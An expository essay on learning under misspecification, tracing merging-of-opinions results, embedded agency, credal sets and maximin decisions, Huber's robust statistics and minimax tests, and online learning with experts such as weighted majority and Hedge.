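# Why learners that cannot model their whole environment might keep sets of models

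## The problem of a learner whose hypotheses leave out the truth

In statistics, economics and computer science, a learner is a procedure that takes in observations one after another and turns them into predictions, or into actions that earn a reward. Its hypothesis class is the collection of models of its environment that it can consider. A Bayesian learner also has a prior, which gives each model a starting weight, and it updates those weights by Bayes' rule as data come in. Most of the theory that explains why this works assumes that one of the models is true. That assumption is hard to defend for a learner of limited size in the real world, which is far more complicated than the learner and may contain opponents who are studying the learner.

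Some researchers have responded by replacing the single probability distribution with a set of distributions and looking for guarantees that hold even for the worst member of the set. This tradition runs from Peter Huber's robust statistics in the 1960s to infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that grew out of the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy's research agenda. Others keep single probabilities and argue that a good enough method of producing them also works when the models are wrong. We begin with the easy case, in which one of the models is true.

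### The guarantee that a true hypothesis gives

A learning problem is realizable if the true environment is in the hypothesis class, and non-realizable otherwise. Statisticians call a model or prior misspecified if it excludes the truth. Game theorists say that a prior over a countable class has a grain of truth if it puts positive weight, however small, on the true hypothesis.

A grain is enough because of a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962, which QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* sets out. Suppose P and Q are probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations, and Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that every event with positive probability under Q also has positive probability under P. If both are conditioned on the first n observations, the largest gap between their probabilities for any one event in the whole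 remaining future goes to zero as n grows, with probability 1 under Q.

Let P be the learner's Bayesian mixture, the average of its hypotheses weighted by the prior, and let Q be the true environment. If the prior gives the truth a positive weight w, then P(E) is at least w·Q(E) for every event E, so Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P. The learner's forecasts of everything still to come therefore end up right. Gelb (2025) notes in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* that if the learner also acts, its forecasts become accurate only for the policy it actually follows. It may stay wrong forever about what other actions would have led to.

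*The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) proves the same theorem with bets. Suppose one bettor believes P, another believes Q, and their forecasts differ by more than some fixed ε infinitely often. Each time, they can agree on a bet, with stakes no larger than 2/ε, from which each expects to gain one dollar. They settle each bet before making the next. By the law of large numbers, the bettor who believes Q is certain of winning a dollar per bet on average in the long run, and the bettor who believes P is certain of the opposite. So Q gives positive probability to an event to which P gives probability zero, which contradicts absolute continuity.

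Miller and Sanchirico take the proof as a reason to trust the theorem less. Absolute continuity requires more than open-mindedness, because Q must agree with P about every long-run average, or other statistic, that P is sure will settle at some value. If one person is certain that a coin has bias 1/2 and another is certain that it has bias 1/2 + ε, their predictions never merge. Restricting both people to the same countable list of possibilities helps only if something explains how they came to share it, and once they share it, most of the learning has already happened.

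Still, absolute continuity is sufficient but not necessary for good prediction. QuantEcon describes a coin that lands heads with probability 0.65, watched by two agents with smooth priors over all biases. Both agents assign probability zero to the event that the frequency of heads tends to exactly 0.65, so the theorem does not cover this coin. Their forecasts for the next flip start at about 0.11 and 0.89 but still converge to 0.65. The gap between their forecasts of the whole future falls from 0.99 to 0.23 over 600 simulated flips. This is a mild failure of the theorem's condition, because the true bias is among the agents' hypotheses and only lacks weight of its own. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (Vovk, 2023) gives a result that does not refer to a true distribution. When two forecasters keep issuing probabilities for the infinite future, either their forecasts converge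 or at least one of them ends up discredited.

### Why a bounded learner loses it

Putting every possible environment into the class does not solve the problem, because a learner must favor some environments over others to learn anything. No-free-lunch theorems show that for any learner there is some task on which it fails and another learner succeeds. A prior that treats all infinite sequences of coin flips alike amounts to certainty that the coin is fair, so it still gives heads probability 1/2 after a million heads in a row. Miller and Sanchirico remark that the uniform distribution, though open-minded over a finite list, is highly opinionated over infinite sequences.

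The hypothesis class also has to fit inside the learner. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast a physical learner with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent whose prior covers all computable environments. AIXI is uncomputable, so it is larger than anything it has to learn about. A physical learner is part of its environment, so a complete model of that environment would have to contain a complete model of the learner, as big as the learner itself, plus the rest of the world. Gelb calls the computational version of this point irreflexivity, meaning that no agent can specify a hypothesis of greater computational complexity than its own.

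The problem remains even if the environment has a short description. Demski and Garrabrant observe that a small agent might know the true laws of physics and the initial conditions but be able to work out only very roughly what follows from them. Bayes' rule requires the probability of each observation under each hypothesis. If the learner cannot compute those probabilities, it cannot tell how much credit the hypothesis deserves.

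The problem is worse when the environment contains other agents, since they can model the learner in turn. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of mapping a road under construction when the builders will see the map and build so as to refute it, which makes an accurate map impossible. Similarly, two players who each predict the other by running the other's program fall into an infinite loop. Realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses, may be unrealistic but is consistent for a single learner in a passive world, whereas it can be contradictory among agents that predict one another. Even a shared list of strategies may not help. John Nachbar showed in 1996 that the best responses to a countable set of strategies need not lie in that set, so a player who optimizes can choose a strategy the others did not consider possible.

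Reflective oracles can restore the grain of truth in games by letting agents give positive probability to one another's true behavior. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced these idealized devices in 2015. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines equipped with the same oracle, and answers at random when a definite answer would produce a paradox. The agents need unlimited processing power, so the result proves consistency but does not solve the problem for a bounded learner.

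A reader who commented on Gelb's essay doubted that irreflexivity matters as much as this suggests. Suppose a learner knows that an unknown function on graphs is one of two. One gives the size of the largest clique, a group of vertices that are all linked to each other. The other gives the size of the largest independent set, a group of vertices with no links between them. No known efficient algorithm computes either number for every graph. But if the learner can choose its own queries, it can submit the graph on n vertices with every link present. The answer is n if the function measures cliques and 1 if it measures independent sets, so one query identifies a function that the learner cannot efficiently compute. The commenter concluded that the difficulty of learning depends on the complexity of the class of functions as a whole, not on that of its members.

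Kosoy accepted the example but called it mostly immaterial, because such cases are rare unless someone contrives them. To make the real world realizable, a hypothesis class would have to contain an exact description of the universe, be feasible to learn, and be something its designers could write down without already knowing the answer. Kosoy finds that combination extremely implausible, which seems right for the universe. The example does show that a learner can sometimes identify what it cannot simulate. This success is limited, because a learner that has found out that the function measures cliques still cannot predict the number for the next large graph.

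### What goes wrong, and what survives

The harm done by leaving out the truth varies from case to case. Suppose a learner assumes that it is seeing flips of a coin of unknown bias, with all biases equally likely. After s heads in n flips, Laplace's rule of succession gives its probability of heads on the next flip as (s + 1)/(n + 2). If the flips actually alternate between heads and tails, this probability tends to 1/2. The learner misses the pattern, but 1/2 is the best forecast that any coin of fixed bias could give.

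Gelb also considers a sequence with 1 head, then 2 tails, then 4 heads, 8 tails, and so on, each run twice as long as the last. After 15 flips the learner has seen 5 heads and 10 tails. It gives tails probability 11/17, about 0.65, but the next 16 flips are heads. It favors tails until five more heads even the count. By the end of that run there are 21 heads in 31 flips, so it gives heads probability 22/33, exactly 2/3, and 32 tails follow. At the end of every run, the learner gives the wrong side a probability at or near 2/3, and this probability converges to 2/3. The runs keep getting longer, and the learner favors the wrong side for roughly the first third of each one, no matter how much data it has seen.

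Even here, Laplace's rule has a guarantee about its regret, which is how much worse it does than a stated comparison. A forecaster's loss on each flip is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so a forecast of 1/2 loses one bit. Over the first 15 flips, Laplace's rule loses about 15.6 bits, and the best fixed coin in hindsight, with tails at 2/3, loses about 13.8. The regret against that coin is therefore about 1.8 bits. After n flips, the regret against the best fixed coin can never exceed log₂(n + 1), which is 4 bits here. A forecaster who knows that the runs double in length loses nothing, so the regret against that forecaster is the full 15.6 bits and keeps growing in proportion to the number of flips.

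Demski and Garrabrant give the general bound for a countable class of hypotheses. A mixture that starts hypothesis h with weight π(h) gives any data at least π(h) times the probability that h gives them, so its total log loss never exceeds h's by more than log(1/π(h)). A hypothesis with prior weight 1/1024 can therefore beat the mixture by at most ten bits in total. This is an agnostic guarantee because it bounds regret against the hypotheses in the class without assuming anything about the true environment.

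The two traditions first diverge on this problem. Kosoy, whom Gelb quotes, says Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", since all their hypotheses have low complexity and they give that false claim probability one. Demski and Garrabrant interpret the mixture more favorably, as a way of dividing trust among experts. On their reading, AIXI need only assume that its competitors are computable, not that the world is. But they concede that without realizability the posterior weights may oscillate forever, and estimates of averages or of causal structure may be badly off. The known optimality results for AIXI's actions, as opposed to its predictions, all assume realizability. A learner that only forecasts can therefore rely on the agnostic guarantee, but one that acts needs something else to rely on.

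### Credal sets, the maximin rule and regret

The set-based tradition uses credal sets, which are closed and convex sets of probability distributions. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members, and closed if it contains its limit points. The lower expectation of a quantity is its smallest expected value under any distribution in the set. Expected values are linear in the probabilities, so checking the corners of the set is enough to find the lower expectation.

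Quaeghebeur (2026), in *Imprecise probability foundations*, gives a small example with three blood groups, A, B and O. The credal set contains every mixture of two parts (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) and one part any distribution over the groups, so it has three corners. A bet pays 1 if the group is A, pays nothing if it is B, and loses 1 if it is O. Its lower expectation is −1/2. The example becomes a decision problem when the opposite bet and the option to decline are added.

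| Option | Expected payoff at (1/2, 1/6, 1/3) | At (1/6, 1/2, 1/3) | At (1/6, 1/6, 2/3) | Lower expectation | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back A against O | 1/6 | −1/6 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |
| Back O against A | −1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | −1/6 | 1/3 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Someone following the maximin rule chooses the option with the highest lower expectation, which here means declining. Someone with a sharp credence, meaning a single distribution, of (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) would back O and expect to gain 1/4. Regret here is an option's shortfall from the best of the three options under whichever distribution is true. Someone minimizing the largest possible regret would also back O, because that regret is 1/3 for backing O and 1/2 for declining. Maximizing the lowest expected payoff and minimizing the largest regret can therefore lead to different actions from the same set of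 distributions.

In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the maximin rule from axioms about preference. The rule fits some choices that no single probability distribution can. In the version of Daniel Ellsberg's urn in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), 30 of 90 marbles are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". The first choice requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires the reverse. If a credal set lets the probability of blue range from 0 to 2/3, the lower expectations are 1/3 for red, 0 for blue, 2/3 for "not red" and 1/3 for "not blue", so maximin reproduces both choices. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein offered a rival explanation in 2009 that keeps single probabilities. They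 suggested that people carry over a habit from ordinary life, where whoever offers a bet may have rigged the odds.

### Three uses of a set

Writers put sets of distributions to three different uses, and an argument for one of them often does nothing for the others.

A hypothesis can be a set of distributions that fixes some features of the environment and leaves the rest open. It is true if the set contains the true distribution. Infra-Bayesians use sets this way, for instance to describe an opponent who chooses which question to bet on. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, the overview of Gelb's series, describes a learner that groups many detailed states into a few coarse ones and uses credal sets to cover whatever might happen at the detailed level, while keeping a performance guarantee for the full environment. But a true hypothesis of this kind can be too broad to be useful, as with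 the set of all distributions, which always contains the true one but gives no guidance.

A set of probability distributions, or credal set, can represent one agent's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a committee whose members each hold one distribution and update it by the ordinary rule. Defenders of exact probabilities tend to hold that people lack them only because their computing power and self-knowledge are limited. Defenders of credal sets reply that even an agent without those limits may, and perhaps should, lack exact probabilities when the evidence is thin, so their usual motive has little to do with limited computation.

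Engineers and statisticians also use sets to design cautious procedures. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) addresses the problem that data in deployment often follow a different distribution from the training data. It models this variation with a credal set, which the designer may infer from several training sets, and derives bounds on the resulting model's error, both with and without realizability. Such a set need not describe anyone's beliefs. A statistician can design an estimator to withstand a whole neighborhood of distributions and still assign a single probability to rain tomorrow.

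## Minimax statistics and Huber's contaminated models, 1950 to today

The idea of designing a procedure that works for every distribution in a set goes back to the mathematician Abraham Wald, whose 1950 book *Statistical Decision Functions* treated statistics as a game against nature. In 1964 Peter Huber made the idea more practical by restricting the set to small departures from a standard model.

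### Wald's game

In Wald's game, nature chooses the true state of the world, θ, and the statistician chooses a procedure, δ, which turns data into a decision. Nature's gain is the statistician's risk, R(θ, δ), which is the average loss from using δ when θ is true. The game supplies the minimax criterion, which is to choose the procedure whose largest risk over all possible states is as small as possible. This is the maximin rule with losses in place of rewards and whole procedures in place of single actions. Statisticians can use it without believing that nature is hostile. Wald (1949), a paper that shares the title *Statistical Decision Functions* with the book, proved that minimax procedures exist under rather weak conditions.

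Minimax procedures can give up accuracy in most cases to gain a little in the worst ones. Suppose we estimate a coin's bias from n flips, with squared error as the loss. *Minimax Procedures* (Kempthorne, 2016) gives the minimax estimate, which is equivalent to adding √n/2 imaginary heads and √n/2 imaginary tails to the data. After 60 heads in 100 flips, that makes 65 heads in 110, or 0.591. The expected loss of this estimate is 1/484 whatever the bias, while that of the plain frequency of heads reaches 1/400 for a fair coin. But the plain frequency does better for every bias below 0.29 or above 0.71, and as n grows it does better everywhere except in a shrinking region around 1/2. The value of a minimax procedure therefore depends heavily on the set of possibilities over which the worst case is taken.

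### Huber's contaminated models

Huber's set starts from a central model that the statistician trusts for most of the data. Suppose someone measures an unknown quantity repeatedly, and the errors roughly follow a distribution G, such as the normal distribution with variance 1. The contamination neighborhood of G contains every distribution of the form (1 − ε)G + εH, where ε is a fixed small number and H can be any distribution. With ε = 0.1, nine measurements in ten follow the central model on average, and the tenth may come from a slipped decimal point or a broken instrument. G and ε completely describe this enormous set, so the statistician never has to model H, which is a large advantage for a learner that cannot model everything.

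The sample mean is the best estimate if the errors are exactly normal, but *Robust statistics* (Loh, 2023) shows that a little contamination can make it very inaccurate. If a fraction ε of the errors come from a distribution H that is symmetric around zero, and the rest are standard normal, then the variance of the mean of n measurements, multiplied by n, is (1 − ε) + ε·E_H[x²]. Here E_H[x²] is the average squared error under H, which has no upper limit. If a tenth of the errors have standard deviation 10 instead of 1, n times the variance rises from 1 to 10.9, so it takes 109 measurements to match the accuracy of ten clean ones.

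Huber considered estimates T that solve Σψ(xᵢ − T) = 0 for some score function ψ. The choice ψ(t) = t gives the mean, and ψ(t) = sign(t) gives the median. Huber's own choice, ψ(t) = max(−k, min(k, t)), leaves small errors unchanged and clips large ones at a point k. With k = 1.14, the measurements −0.5, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 12 have a mean of 2.5, a median of 0.3 and a Huber estimate of 0.41. If the 12 becomes 1,200, the mean rises to 240.1 and the other two estimates do not change.

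For large samples with symmetric errors and a smooth enough score, n times the variance of such an estimate is E[ψ²]/(E[ψ′])², where ψ′ is the slope of ψ. The worst contamination for the clipped score lies entirely beyond k, where ψ² takes its largest value, k², and ψ′ is zero. It therefore adds as much as possible to the numerator and nothing to the denominator.

Many choices of H do this, but for one of them the clipped score is also optimal. With that H, the errors have density (1 − ε)φ(x) for |x| ≤ k, where φ is the standard normal density, and (1 − ε)φ(k)·e^(−k(|x| − k)) for |x| > k. The density has a normal center and exponential tails. For any density f, the score function of the maximum likelihood estimate is −f′/f. Here that equals x in the center and ±k in the tails, which is Huber's clipped score. So no score function does better against this distribution, and no distribution in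 the neighborhood is worse for the clipped score. This distribution is called least favorable, meaning that the best achievable performance is worse for it than for any other member of the set. Its tails are lighter than one might expect of a worst case because an estimate built for gross outliers could discard them, so errors that look almost normal do more damage.

The density must have total probability 1, and this ties k to ε. The center contributes (1 − ε)(1 − 2Φ(−k)), where Φ(−k) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −k, and the two tails contribute (1 − ε)·2φ(k)/k. Setting the sum equal to 1 and rearranging gives

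2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = ε/(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.1, the right side is 0.1111. At k = 1.14, φ(k) is 0.2083 and Φ(−k) is 0.1271, so the left side is 0.3655 − 0.2543 = 0.1112. A statistician who allows for 10 percent contamination should therefore clip at about 1.14 standard deviations. The estimate approaches the mean as ε shrinks to zero and k grows without limit, and the median as ε approaches 1 and k falls to zero.

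The table gives n times the variance for large samples.

| Estimate | All errors normal | A tenth of errors with standard deviation 10 | Worst symmetric contamination, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 10.9 | No limit |
| Median | 1.57 | 1.90 | 1.94 |
| Huber, k = 1.14 | 1.08 | 1.43 | 1.49 |

Clipping increases the variance on clean data by 8 percent, which is small for the protection it gives against contamination. But the result assumes that the statistician knows ε and the spread of the clean errors, and that the contamination is symmetric. If the contamination can all fall on one side, it also causes a bias. Loh shows that 10 percent contamination can then bias the median by up to 0.14 standard deviations, and that no estimate that shifts along with the data can guarantee a smaller bias. The median's random error falls to that size after about 100 measurements. More data will reduce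 the random error further, but not the bias.

### Clipped tests and capacities

The same problem arises when deciding between two hypotheses. The classical test between distributions P₀ and P₁ multiplies the ratios p₁(x)/p₀(x) for all observations and favors P₁ if the product is large. Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, objected that a single very small or very large ratio can decide the outcome, and proposed limiting each ratio to a fixed range. Suppose P₀ and P₁ are normal with variance 1 and means 0 and 1, so the ratio is e^(x − 1/2). Twenty observations at 1.2 favor P₁ by about 1.2 million to 1. One further observation at −20 changes this to about 665 to 1 in favor of P₀. If the ratios are limited to between 1/5 and 5, the same observation only reduces the odds for P₁ to about 240,000 to 1. For these two distributions, those limits are the minimax choice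 if just under 1 percent of the data may be contaminated.

The clipped test is optimal because it is the ordinary ratio test between two distributions, one from each neighborhood, that are as hard to tell apart as any such pair. According to *Old Bands, New Tracks* (2015), this pair is least favorable for every sample size under Huber's criterion.

Huber and Strassen (1973), in *Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities*, showed that the minimax test between two sets of distributions is always an ordinary test between one fixed pair of distributions when 2-alternating capacities describe both sets. For each event A, let v(A) be the largest probability that any distribution in a set gives to A. The function v is a 2-alternating capacity if v(A or B) + v(A and B) never exceeds v(A) + v(B). This condition is in a certain sense also necessary for the result. Contamination neighborhoods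 satisfy it, since there v(A) is (1 − ε)G(A) + ε for any nonempty event.

Minimax tests are attractive for a learner with little computing power because the difficult work happens at the design stage. Fauß, Zoubir and Poor (2021), in *Minimax Robust Detection*, point out that a minimax test has the same form and complexity as an ordinary one, while Bayesian methods that learn the unknown parameters as they go can be prohibitively complex. However, a minimax test tolerates uncertainty without reducing it. They also report that designing such tests for three or more hypotheses is much harder and may be impossible for a fixed sample size, though strictly minimax tests exist if the statistician can decide after each observation whether to continue.

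*Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests* (2024) adapts Huber's test to data that arrive as a stream. *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives least favorable distributions for neighborhoods based on total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In the symmetric case, the paper recovers Huber's classical results.

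### From contaminated data to contaminated priors

A Bayesian may trust the model of the data but doubt the prior. Berger and Berliner (1986) therefore applied Huber's formula to the prior in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*. They considered all priors of the form (1 − ε)π₀ + εq, where π₀ is the prior the analyst wrote down, q is a contamination and ε is the amount of error in π₀ that the analyst thinks possible. This set describes someone's uncertain opinion, whereas Huber's neighborhood described what might be wrong with the data.

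An analyst first computes the range of posterior probabilities as q varies. Suppose π₀ treats all biases of a coin as equally likely, and the coin lands heads 8 times in 10. Under π₀, the probability that the coin favors heads is then 0.967. If ε is 0.1 and q can be anything, the probability ranges from 0.918 to 0.976. The low end comes from a q that puts all its probability on a bias of exactly 1/2, and the high end from one that puts it all on 0.8, where the data are most probable. The conclusion hardly depends on the doubtful part of the prior, so the analyst could reasonably stop there. Berger and Berliner also studied smaller classes, such as single-peaked contaminations that keep the whole prior single-peaked, which exclude some of the more artificial cases.

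Most of their paper, though, is about how to return to a single prior. The analyst picks the member of the class that makes the observed data most probable and uses it for the rest of the analysis. In the coin example, this is the prior with its extra weight at 0.8, which gives 0.976. The method is meant to guard against a bad prior, but here it gives the most confident answer in the range because it selects the prior that best fits the data.

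### The single belief behind a cautious choice

Someone who thinks that beliefs should be single distributions can accept all of these procedures and use the minimax theorem to argue that they don't require sets. Suppose nature has to move first by announcing a prior over the states, and the statistician then replies with the best procedure for that prior. By the theorem, nature can still impose as much risk as in the original game, where the statistician moved first. The prior that achieves this is the least favorable prior, and the minimax procedure is a best reply to it. A Bayesian who held that prior could therefore behave, on that one problem, exactly like a cautious statistician with a set.

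The maximin rule recommends declining both bets on blood groups. Someone with the sharp credence (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is in the credal set, could also decline, because under that distribution declining and both bets have an expected payoff of zero. But that person could just as well bet on O, which the maximin rule does not allow. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, describe the same difference for someone who must guess a yes-or-no outcome, knows nothing about it and loses 1 for a wrong guess. Every way of guessing is optimal against the least favorable distribution, fifty-fifty, but only tossing a fair coin is minimax.

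Defenders of sets reply that the least favorable prior changes with the loss function and is nobody's belief about the world. For estimating a coin's bias θ under squared error, Kempthorne shows that the least favorable prior is a bell-shaped curve around 1/2, with a standard deviation of 0.15 for 100 flips and 0.05 for 10,000. If this prior were a belief, planning a longer experiment would have to make the statistician more confident that the coin is nearly fair. If the loss is instead the squared error divided by θ(1 − θ), the observed frequency of heads becomes minimax and the least favorable prior becomes uniform.

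Grünwald and Dawid explain where this dependence comes from. For any loss function, they define the entropy of a distribution as the smallest expected loss available to someone who knows that distribution. Under broad conditions, the minimax act is optimal against whichever distribution in the set has the highest entropy. Suppose two people know only that a number is a whole number from 0 to 10. One is a forecaster who faces logarithmic loss and should act as if all eleven values were equally likely. The other must name one number and pays the squared error. That person should name 5, which is optimal against a distribution with half its weight on 0 and half on 10. Both people know equally little about the number, and it would be odd to read the second distribution as the belief of the person who named 5, since it gives 5 no probability.

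The least favorable distribution can change with the loss function, but Huber's tests are an exception. Fauß and colleagues stress that the least favorable pair for a Huber–Strassen test depends only on the two sets, not on the penalties for the two kinds of error, so one sharp belief about the data fits the statistician's behavior over a range of problems. This does not extend to estimation. For the same neighborhood of the normal distribution, minimizing the worst variance leads to Huber's clipped score, while minimizing the worst bias leads to the median. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that no single distribution fits both of the common choices in Ellsberg's urn problem. The argument for sharp beliefs therefore works for one decision at a time, but a person's choices across several decisions can reveal a set of distributions.

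The argument also needs the minimax theorem to hold. *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2022) states the standard version, which covers finitely many states and requires that nature can choose a prior and the statistician can randomize. For credal sets over finitely many outcomes, with bounded losses, Grünwald and Dawid need only that the set is closed and convex. With infinitely many states the theorem can fail. In the 2022 paper's counterexample, each side names a number from 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and whoever names the smaller number wins 1 from the other. A side that knows the other's prior or randomized rule can name a number small enough to win almost every time. The statistician's worst-case loss is therefore 1 for every rule, but no ordinary prior reproduces that worst case, because against any given prior the statistician can bring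 the expected loss as close as desired to −1.

The theorem does hold under stronger assumptions, for example if the set of states is compact (closed and bounded, for ordinary parameters) and the risks vary continuously. It also holds for bounded risks if priors need only be finitely additive, which means that the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive events need not add up to the probability that one of them happens. Duanmu and colleagues prove a version for every statistical decision problem by allowing infinitesimal probabilities. A defender of sharp beliefs can use these results, but the priors they supply are even harder to recognize as anyone's opinion.

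### High-dimensional data and several training sets

Researchers have since defined similar sets around transition probabilities in reinforcement learning and around economic models that a decision maker suspects are wrong. Statisticians have also studied whether Huber's approach is computationally feasible when each data point has thousands of coordinates. They often assume a harsher form of contamination, in which an adversary inspects n clean data points and replaces εn of them.

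Loh compares several ways of estimating the center of such data. Taking the median of each coordinate separately gives an error of order ε√d, where d is the number of coordinates. John Tukey's generalization of the median does much better. It scores each candidate center by the smallest number of data points on one side of any plane through it, and the Tukey median is the candidate with the highest score. For normal data its error is of order ε + √(d/n), where n is the number of data points, so with enough data the error no longer depends on the number of coordinates. But computing the Tukey median takes about n^(d−1) steps, which is 10²⁷ for 1,000 points in 10 dimensions.

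A filtering algorithm by Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues avoids most of this error. Outliers that move the mean far in some direction must also spread the data out in that direction. The algorithm therefore finds the direction in which the data vary most, flags the points that lie suspiciously far out along it, and repeats. For contaminated normal data, the error is of order ε√log(1/ε), provided the number of samples is somewhat more than proportional to d. With ε = 0.1 and 10,000 coordinates, this is 0.15, ignoring constant factors, compared with 10 for the separate medians. A learner with limited computing power can thus get close to the best possible worst-case guarantee, at least when the clean data are normal. In 2023, Loh described achieving this for more general families of distributions as ongoing research.

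Contamination neighborhoods are also used in learning theory. One method in *Credal Learning Theory* fits a distribution to each training set, surrounds each fitted distribution with a contamination neighborhood, and takes the smallest convex set containing all the neighborhoods as the credal set. The resulting bounds include the classical ones as special cases, but they still require a form of realizability, because they assume that the credal set contains the distribution of the new data.

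That assumption can fail even in simple cases. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the first training set contains three 4s, three 5s and three 6s, and the second contains six 5s and two 6s. A second construction sets the lowest allowed probability of each value to its smallest positive frequency in any training set, which gives 1/3 for 4, 1/3 for 5 and 1/4 for 6. The resulting credal set excludes the frequencies of the second training set, because 4 never occurs there. The paper avoids the plain minimum because, if the training sets did not overlap, it would give a lower probability of zero to values the learner had seen. The contamination construction never excludes a fitted distribution, since each one belongs to its own neighborhood, but the designer still has to choose the size of each neighborhood before seeing the new data.

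## Predicting sequences chosen by an adversary, 1956 to 2012

Huber's procedures need a central model that is right about most of the data. Another line of work assumes nothing about where the data come from. It began in game theory in the 1950s, and computer scientists took it up around 1990. The learner has a fixed list of predictors or actions, called experts, and tries to do almost as well as the best of them on any sequence, even one that an adversary designs to make it fail.

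### Blackwell's and Hannan's rules

Fudenberg and Levine (1995), in *Conditional Universal Consistency*, explain the goal with the game of matching pennies. In each round a player guesses heads or tails and wins if the guess matches the outcome. No method of guessing guarantees winning more than half the rounds against every opponent. But if heads turns up in 70 percent of the rounds, someone who knew this frequency in advance could win 70 percent of them by always guessing heads. David Blackwell in 1956 and James Hannan in 1957 found the first rules that, without knowing the frequency, do at least as well in the long run as always guessing the more frequent outcome, for every sequence.

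Blackwell (1956), in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, considered games in which each round's payoff is a vector, or list of numbers. Kroer, in a lecture note, calls a set of vectors approachable if the player can make the average payoff vector's distance from the set shrink to zero, whatever the opponent does. This applies to learning if the vector records, for each of N actions, how much less the player would have lost in that round by taking it. The player then wants the average vector to approach the set of vectors with no positive entries.

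Regret matching chooses each action with probability proportional to its accumulated regret, which is the learner's total loss so far minus the total loss that action would have given. It ignores actions whose regret is negative. Let R be the vector of positive accumulated regrets. The next round's vector of expected regrets is then at a right angle to R. If there are N actions and losses lie between 0 and 1, the squared length of R therefore grows by at most N per round, and after T rounds the regret against the best fixed action is at most √(NT). For 16 actions and 10,000 rounds this is 400, or 0.04 per round. Hannan's rules also have an average regret of order 1/√T whatever the opponent plays, according to Gilliland's *Approximation to Bayes Risk in Sequences of Non-Finite Decision Problems*.

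Both methods randomize, and Fudenberg and Levine explain why any such rule must. An opponent who can predict a deterministic player's next guess can make every guess wrong. Either always guessing heads or always guessing tails would have been right at least half the time, so after T rounds the player's regret against the better of the two is at least T/2. A player who randomizes can avoid this even if the opponent knows the probabilities, as long as the opponent doesn't know the result of the draw.

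The most obvious deterministic rule is to follow the leader, which means copying the expert with the smallest total loss so far. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which this rule does badly. One expert's losses are 1/2, 0, 1, 0, 1, and the other's are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, with both continuing to alternate. From the second round on, the leader is always the expert about to lose 1. Over T rounds, a learner using the rule loses almost T in total, while each expert loses only about T/2.

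### Weighted votes and exponential weights

*The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) improved on the halving algorithm, an older method for yes-or-no predictions. The halving algorithm follows the majority of the experts that have not yet made a mistake. If some expert is always right, each mistake the learner makes eliminates at least half of the remaining experts, so with 16 experts it makes at most four mistakes. But if every expert errs at some point, the learner eventually has no experts left.

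Littlestone and Warmuth reduced the weight of an expert that made a mistake instead of eliminating the expert. Suppose the learner follows the weighted majority and, whenever the majority is wrong, halves the weight of every expert that was wrong. At least half the total weight was on the wrong side, so the total falls to at most 3/4 of its previous value. With 16 experts of initial weight 1, the total after the learner makes M mistakes is at most 16·(3/4)^M, while an expert that has made m mistakes still has a weight of at least (1/2)^m. The total includes that expert's weight, so M ≤ 2.41(m + 4). If the best expert makes ten mistakes, the learner makes at most 33. A learner that instead picks an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and reduces weights by less after mistakes can bring its long-run rate of mistakes as close as desired to the best expert's.

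According to *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (2025), Vladimir Vovk first proposed the exponentially weighted forecaster in 1990. In *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (1995), Freund and Schapire extended weighted voting to any losses between 0 and 1. In each round, their algorithm, Hedge, divides its weight among N experts, giving more to those that have done better so far. The adversary may choose the losses after seeing this division.

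Let L(k) be expert k's total loss so far. Hedge gives expert k a weight w(k) proportional to e^(−ηL(k)), where the learning rate η controls how quickly the weights respond to losses. If expert k then loses ℓ(k), the learner loses the weighted average

h = Σ w(k)·ℓ(k).

De Rooij and colleagues derive the regret bound by comparing h with a quantity that is easier to add up over rounds, the mix loss:

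m = −(1/η)·ln Σ w(k)·e^(−ηℓ(k)).

Let W be the average of e^(−ηL(k)) over all N experts. W starts at 1, and each round multiplies it by the sum inside the logarithm, so the mix losses over T rounds add up to −(1/η)·ln W for the final W. If the best expert's total loss is L\*, that expert alone contributes e^(−ηL\*)/N to the average, so the final W is at least that large. The total mix loss is therefore at most L\* + (ln N)/η.

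The remaining step uses Hoeffding's inequality, which implies that h exceeds m by at most η/8 in any round when the losses lie between 0 and 1. Adding this up over T rounds gives

regret against the best expert ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The first term is large when η is small, because the learner is slow to favor good experts, and the second is large when η is large, because the learner overreacts to single rounds. Setting η = √(8 ln N/T) makes the two terms equal and gives a bound of √((T/2) ln N).

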